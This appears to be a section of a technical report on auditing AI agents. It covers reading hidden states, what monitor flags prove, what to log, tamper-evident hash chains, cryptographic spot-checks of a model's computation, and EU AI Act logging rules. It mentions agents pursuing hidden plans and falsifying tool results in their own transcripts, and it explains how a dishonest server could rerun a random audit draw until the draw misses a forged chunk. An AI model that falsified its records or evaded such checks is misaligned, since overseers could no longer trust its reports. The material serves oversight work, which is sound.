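Hidden states might reveal information that an agent didn't write down, but an investigator needs a tool to interpret them. The logit lens shows which tokens the hidden state at each layer makes most likely. A sparse autoencoder splits the state into features, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them. Researchers can also train a language model to take a hidden state as input and answer questions about it.

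Sentences are the easiest output to read and probably the easiest to trust too much, because the translating model produces fluent text whether or not the hidden state contains the answer. It might describe an agent that was browsing a private dataset as "trying to steal the solutions" because that explanation is plausible. Feature labels can also mislead. A feature labelled "deception" might activate on any text about deception, including an instruction to avoid it.

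Researchers can test such a tool on cases with known answers. They might train a model to pursue a goal that it never mentions, then check whether the tool identifies the goal from hidden states. They also need a control in which the tool receives only the transcript, because if it gives the same answer, the hidden states have added nothing.

A stricter test is to change the hidden state. If the tool indicates that an agent is acting because it believes its task is impossible, the researcher can weaken the part of the state that the tool links to that belief and see whether the behaviour changes. The researcher can compare the result with random changes of the same size, since any large disturbance might stop the agent. Even a tool that passes may work less well on goals that arose naturally than on goals planted by researchers.

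False readings are a bigger problem when the investigator is looking for something rare. Suppose 5 of 1,300 transcripts involve a hidden plan, and a tool detects 90% of real plans but also reports a plan in 2% of the other transcripts. It will produce four or five correct readings and about 26 false ones. Each reading is therefore weak evidence alone, but it gives the investigator a lead to check against the agent's messages and actions.

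### Keeping raw states for better tools

One reason to store raw hidden states now is that the tools for interpreting them may improve. Nobody can know yet which layer or token a later tool will need, so this would mean storing the states for every layer and token.

METR describes most of the Hugging Face transcripts as very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged 2 million, the 1,300 transcripts would contain 2.6 billion tokens. Storing their hidden states would take about 3.4 PB for a model the size of Llama-3.1-70B, compared with about 10 GB for the text. OpenAI would also have had to store the states of tens of thousands of other agents, since it could not know in advance which ones would matter.

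Keeping the weights, text and settings preserves most of the options that stored states would, because replay can regenerate the states for a new tool. It also allows experiments that check the tool's readings, which stored states alone do not. OpenAI moved its internal research model, which ran most of the agents, to restricted storage, so OpenAI may still be able to replay that model's runs. Replay can't recover text that is missing from a transcript. Stored states could help recover it, but a second copy of the text would also fill the gaps and take up a tiny fraction of the space.

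Saving raw states is more justified when the operator expects to lose the weights or the ability to run them accurately. The operator could then save the states from every layer for a short period before each irreversible action. For a 70B model, the states for the 200 tokens before a payment would take up 262 MB. In the invoice example, that record might include the transfer at step 9 but miss step 3, where the agent chose the wrong email.

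## What to log, how much weight it carries, and what the rules require

If a supplier disputes a transfer made by an invoice-paying agent, and the log shows that the monitor raised no alarm, the operator may offer the log as evidence that the transfer was right. The weight of that evidence depends on what share of wrong outputs the monitor flags, what share of right outputs it flags, and how often outputs are wrong.

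### What a clean record shows about one action

Bayes' rule combines the three numbers:

P(wrong | no flag) = P(no flag | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(no flag)

Suppose a monitor flags 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, and 5% of all outputs are wrong. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong, and the monitor misses 20 of them. It also leaves 855 of the 950 right outputs unflagged, so an unflagged output has a 2.3% chance of being wrong (20/875). The monitor flags 30 wrong outputs and 95 right ones, so a flagged output has a 24% chance of being wrong (30/125).

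The clean record has lowered the chance of error from 5% to 2.3%. That is a real improvement, but an operator who made 1,000 unflagged payments should still expect about 23 of them to be wrong. The same monitor gives very different results at other base rates:

| Share of all outputs that are wrong | Chance of error if unflagged | Chance of error if flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 24% |
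| 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 31% | 86% |

Writing the rule in odds separates the monitor's contribution from the base rate:

odds of error afterwards = odds of error before × likelihood ratio

For an unflagged output, the likelihood ratio for error is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, whatever the base rate. For a flagged output, it is 0.6/0.1, or 6. To lower an unflagged output's chance of error from 5% to 0.1%, a monitor that flags 10% of correct outputs would have to catch more than 98% of incorrect ones.

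Suppliers don't dispute payments at random, so disputed payments may be wrong more often than others. If half of them are wrong, the bottom row of the table applies, and a clean record leaves a 31% chance of error. The monitor may also be worse at catching the errors that lead to disputes. If any error in the disputed payment would be a confident one, and the monitor flags only 20% of those, a clean record lowers the chance of error only from 50% to 47%.

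The monitor's rates are estimates too. If the operator measured the 60% on 50 wrong outputs, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. At a base rate of 5%, the chance of error in an unflagged output would then be between 1.5% and 3.0%.

### Several clean signals from one run

Most operators record more than one signal, but each clean result counts as fully new evidence only if the monitors make their mistakes independently. If they do, and every monitor has the same rates as the first, two clean results leave a 1.0% chance of error, and five leave 0.09%, or about one in 1,100.

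These figures are right only if the monitors miss different errors. Token probabilities, entropy and probe scores all come from the same hidden states in the same run. When a model confidently recalls a wrong date, the logprob is close to zero, the entropy is low, and a probe may well give a low risk score. If five monitors always agreed, the chance of error after five clean results would be 2.3%, the same as after one clean result.

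Real signals fall somewhere between these extremes. An independent second monitor would miss eight of the 20 wrong outputs that the first monitor misses. Suppose instead that the second monitor relies on much the same information and misses 16 of them, while leaving 812 of the 855 right outputs unflagged. The chance of error after two clean results is then 16/828, or 1.9%, nearly twice the figure we would get by assuming independence. That assumption also overstates the chance of error after two flags, which is 65% for independent monitors but 24% for monitors that always agree.

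The operator can avoid this by treating the whole set of signals as one detector. They take graded outputs, pick those with the same combination of flags as the disputed output, and count how many were wrong. Ten yes-or-no signals have 1,024 possible combinations, too many to fill with examples, so a regression trained on all the signals together is usually more practical. The regression also measures how much each signal adds once the others are known, and a signal that adds nothing should get no extra weight.

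Evidence from outside the run is more likely to be independent. Checking the account number against the supplier's own records can fail if those records are out of date, but outdated records have little to do with what makes a probe fail.

### Which fields to keep

The sizes in the table are for a request of 1,000 tokens to a model like Llama-3.1-70B, from the earlier storage calculation.

| Field | Size | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support | When to keep it |
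|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, with token identifiers and tool results | About 10 KB | Correctness, if someone checks the answer against an outside source | Stability, because it covers only one run | Always |
| Settings for replay, with a hash | Up to 4 KB | Correct execution | Correctness | Always |
| Top 20 logprobs | 160 KB | Stability of a short answer under resampling | Stability under rewording | Always for tokens that decide an answer or action, otherwise on a sample |
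| Probe scores, with probe and model versions | 4 bytes to 4 KB | Correctness, for inputs like the probe's test data | Correctness for other inputs | Always |
| Selected hidden states (one layer, last token) | 16.4 KB | Familiar input, by distance from tested inputs | Correctness, without a tested probe | On a random sample and on a trigger |
| Full hidden states | 1.31 GB | Correct execution, by comparison with a trusted run | Correctness or stability | On a trigger, if replay will be impossible |

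Without the logprobs, the fields marked "always" come to less than 20 KB per request. Replay can regenerate the logprobs and hidden states, but customers of a hosted model can't replay a run, so they should keep whatever the provider returns.

The separate log of executed commands also belongs in the "always" group for agents, because an agent can falsify the tool results in its own transcript.

A trigger works only if the earlier data is still available when the trigger fires. A recorder that switches on when the invoice agent makes a payment would miss the agent's earlier choice of email. The trigger should therefore start a replay of the whole run or save a buffer that goes back far enough to include that choice.

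### Logs that begin with an alarm

Saving records only after an alarm uses the least space, but it produces a misleading dataset. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the log would contain only the 125 flagged ones, of which 24% are wrong, although the true error rate is 5%. It would omit the 20 errors that the monitor missed, so nobody could use it to estimate the miss rate, which is needed to calculate how strongly a clean record indicates a correct output.

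The gap also affects any monitor the operator builds next. A probe trained on this log learns to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones only among those that already looked suspicious. If a new monitor could catch most of the 20 missed errors, testing it on the log wouldn't show this, because the log doesn't contain those errors.

Selective recording can create relationships that don't exist in the traffic. Suppose 10% of requests have unfamiliar inputs and 10% have high entropy, the two are unrelated, and the alarm fires on either. In the log, 10% of the high-entropy records have unfamiliar inputs, but all of the low-entropy records do, because nothing else could have triggered the alarm. A reader who didn't know the recording rule might conclude that unfamiliar inputs make the model more certain.

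To avoid these problems, the operator should also record a random sample of unflagged outputs and store each record's chance of selection. An analyst can then estimate totals by weighting each record by one divided by that chance. At the rates above, the monitor would leave 875,000 of a million outputs unflagged. A 2% sample of those would contain 17,500 outputs, including about 400 errors. Each sampled error counts as 50, which gives an estimate of 20,000 missed errors, accurate to within about 2,000.

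Grading is usually the harder part. A person would have to check 17,500 outputs to get that estimate, but checking 1,000 of them would give an error rate of about 2.3% among unflagged outputs, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points.

If staff cancel every transfer a monitor flags, the log will have no record of what would have happened otherwise. Staff need to keep grading the cancelled transfers as right or wrong, or the monitor's false alarms will look like prevented losses.

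### What makes a log credible to an outsider

An operator under investigation has a reason to present its records favourably. Supervisors, courts and customers can give the records more weight if the operator has limited its own choices about how to present them.

First, the operator should fix thresholds in advance. If a probe's risk score for the disputed payment was 0.62, an operator who sets the threshold afterwards can choose 0.65 and report that the probe did not flag the payment. A critic can likewise search the signals afterwards for one that flagged the output. With 20 independent signals that each flag 10% of correct outputs, at least one will flag a given correct output 88% of the time. Before the system goes live, the operator should give an outside party a copy of the thresholds, the probe weights and the rule for combining signals, and it should date every later change.

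Time-stamped commitments make later edits visible. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry's code depends on the entry before it:

cₙ = hash(recordₙ, cₙ₋₁)

Changing one record changes its code and every later one. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) also recommends signing each agent action with a key the agent doesn't hold and storing the receipts where the agent can't reach them. Its author is building a tool of this kind. A log that someone could silently alter can still be useful evidence, although the article claims it has no evidentiary value. METR's investigators learned a great deal from transcripts they knew contained false entries, partly by matching them against the agents' messages.

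A chain alone protects the log against the agent but not against the operator, which can change a record and rebuild everything after it. The operator therefore has to send the latest code to an independent time-stamping service at short intervals. If it does so every hour, it can rewrite at most the last hour of records unnoticed. It should also add a secret random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise anyone who sees the code for a short record, such as a payment amount, could find the amount by trying every possibility.

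A commitment shows that a record hasn't changed since the time stamp, but not that it was true when the operator wrote it. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) addresses this for the model's computation. Its system splits a run into chunks and commits to the activations at every boundary between them. After the commitment, a random draw selects some chunks, and the server must prove cryptographically that it did their arithmetic correctly. It must always prove the chunks that touch the prompt and the answer. The verifier can check the proof without the weights.

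For Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong divided the run into 163 chunks and proved the first, the last and three chosen at random from the rest. The proof took 21 minutes to produce and 46 seconds to check. A single false chunk in the middle had a 3 in 161 chance of being selected, or 1.9%, so a 95% chance of catching it would require 160 independent audits of the same fault. Drawing 20 random chunks instead of three would raise the chance in each audit to 12.4%.

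If the draw depends only on the server's own commitments, a dishonest server can alter a commitment, see which chunks the draw selects, and try again until the draw misses the false chunk. On GPT-2, a much smaller model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Even if the draw caught 99.9% of attempts, the server would succeed in about 12.5 seconds on average. Lim and Yong therefore call for an outside service that accepts exactly one set of commitments per request before anyone knows the random number that determines the draw.

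Their proofs also cover a fixed-point version of the model, not the floating-point version that ordinary servers run. In a test on Wikipedia text, the two versions agreed on the most likely token at about 85% of positions. A valid proof is therefore not evidence that an earlier run on an ordinary server was correct. An operator who can give a verifier access to the weights would probably do better with exact replay for now.

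Complete coverage is harder to demonstrate, because a hash chain can't reveal a record that the operator never wrote. Numbering requests as they arrive helps, since a gap in the numbers shows that a record is missing. Comparing the log with someone else's records is a stronger check. If the log contains 9,950 transfers and the bank received 10,000, the operator must account for the other 50. The operator should also list outages and the requests that its recorder dropped under load.

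Finally, someone other than the operator has to be able to choose which records to examine. If the operator picks the cases, even a perfect hash chain shows only that those cases are genuine. Having reviewers work inside the company, as METR's did at OpenAI, limits the exposure of users' data and model weights. But the company then controls how long they stay and what they may investigate, so their report should state both.

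### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* says that such systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
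- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer, the organisation using the system, monitor its operation

The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those systems must be able to log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

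The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of high-risk systems. The first is sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The second is AI used as a safety component in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives deadlines of 2 December 2027 for the Annex III group and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I group. The original deadlines were in August 2026 and August 2027.

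Help Net Security points out that the Act never mentions AI agents by name, and that whether a system is high-risk depends on what it does. A general-purpose language model isn't high-risk by itself, but a system built on it to screen job applicants can be. The invoice agent might well fall outside Article 12.

The logging rules in Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) don't mention hidden states, token probabilities or confidence scores. The general purposes in Article 12 could still cover some internal signals. If a provider already runs a probe that raises alarms about risky outputs, those alarms seem to be events relevant to identifying risk, and the provider would be wise to log them. A duty to store hidden states is much harder to derive from the text.

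AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, gives more detail in a non-binding guide. Its list of common log fields includes the model version and configuration, inputs and outputs, quality metrics such as accuracy, and any alerts the system generates. The list does not include hidden states. In an example about face recognition for workplace attendance, the suggested record includes the confidence level of each identification.

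Articles 19 and 26(6), which AESIA reproduces, require providers and deployers each to keep the automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires.

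Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. A company that builds a hiring tool on a hosted model controls its own record of prompts and answers but not the model provider's internal data. These articles also don't require anyone to keep the weights or software needed for replay, so those could easily be gone while the transcript still exists.

A 2026 amendment may give such a company some leverage. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the deadlines. The law also amends Article 25 so that the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier must specify in a written agreement the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The agreement could include logprobs or a promise to archive the weights, although the Act doesn't require either.

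The amendment left Article 12 unchanged but allowed it to be limited for some Annex I products. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product rules protect people at least as well, so that requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 can be relaxed. That range includes Articles 12 and 19 but not the deployer's duty in Article 26.

### Two logging standards

Companies need more detail than Article 12 provides, and technical standards were supposed to supply it. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, cites delays in preparing standards as one reason that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

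ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard for AI system logging. Members voted on a draft from November 2025 to February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). In June, Smith reported that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage (*Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). The German standards body's project page (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*) now refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that the international text is finished. The page still labels the European version as a final draft.

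The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) records that the draft went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026 and classes it as not harmonised. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and has clauses on choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice over time and protecting the logs. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical specification, and the European one connects it to the Act.

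Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that by early December 2026 the Commission had cited only one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management. No logging standard yet gives a company a presumption of compliance with Article 12. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets a draft AI standard skip the final vote if its enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next edition, so the first could appear sooner but with known shortcomings.

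Neither standard seems likely to require internal model data. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by a German engineering association, summarises the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970. The draft requires logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Its fields include error codes, severity, retries, time stamps and the component involved, but it doesn't prescribe a fixed format. The summary mentions neither hidden states nor confidence. It says third parties may be given access if they have the right permissions and can keep the data secure.

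### What OpenTelemetry records

Many engineers will first encounter AI logging through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names and formats for telemetry. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a span represents one call to a model that produces a response or requests a tool call. The conventions are still in "Development" status, so field names may change, and operators should record which version they used.

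An older version, 1.27.0, has fields for the full prompt and response, the model name, temperature, token limit, stop sequences and the penalties that discourage repetition. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists later fields for an agent's name, identifier and description, which have moved to a separate collection. Most of these fields record information already available to the software calling the model. That software usually doesn't have access to the batch size or GPU type, so its spans won't normally contain enough information to replay a run exactly.

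Logs may lack even the text of prompts and answers. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, from the same older version, made capturing this text optional and required tools that capture it to offer a way to turn capture off, partly because users may enter personal information. A newer overview by OpenObserve, a company that sells monitoring software, describes prompt and response content as opt-in. An operator who accepts the defaults could therefore have six months of logs showing when an agent called the model and how many tokens it used, but not the text the model received or produced.
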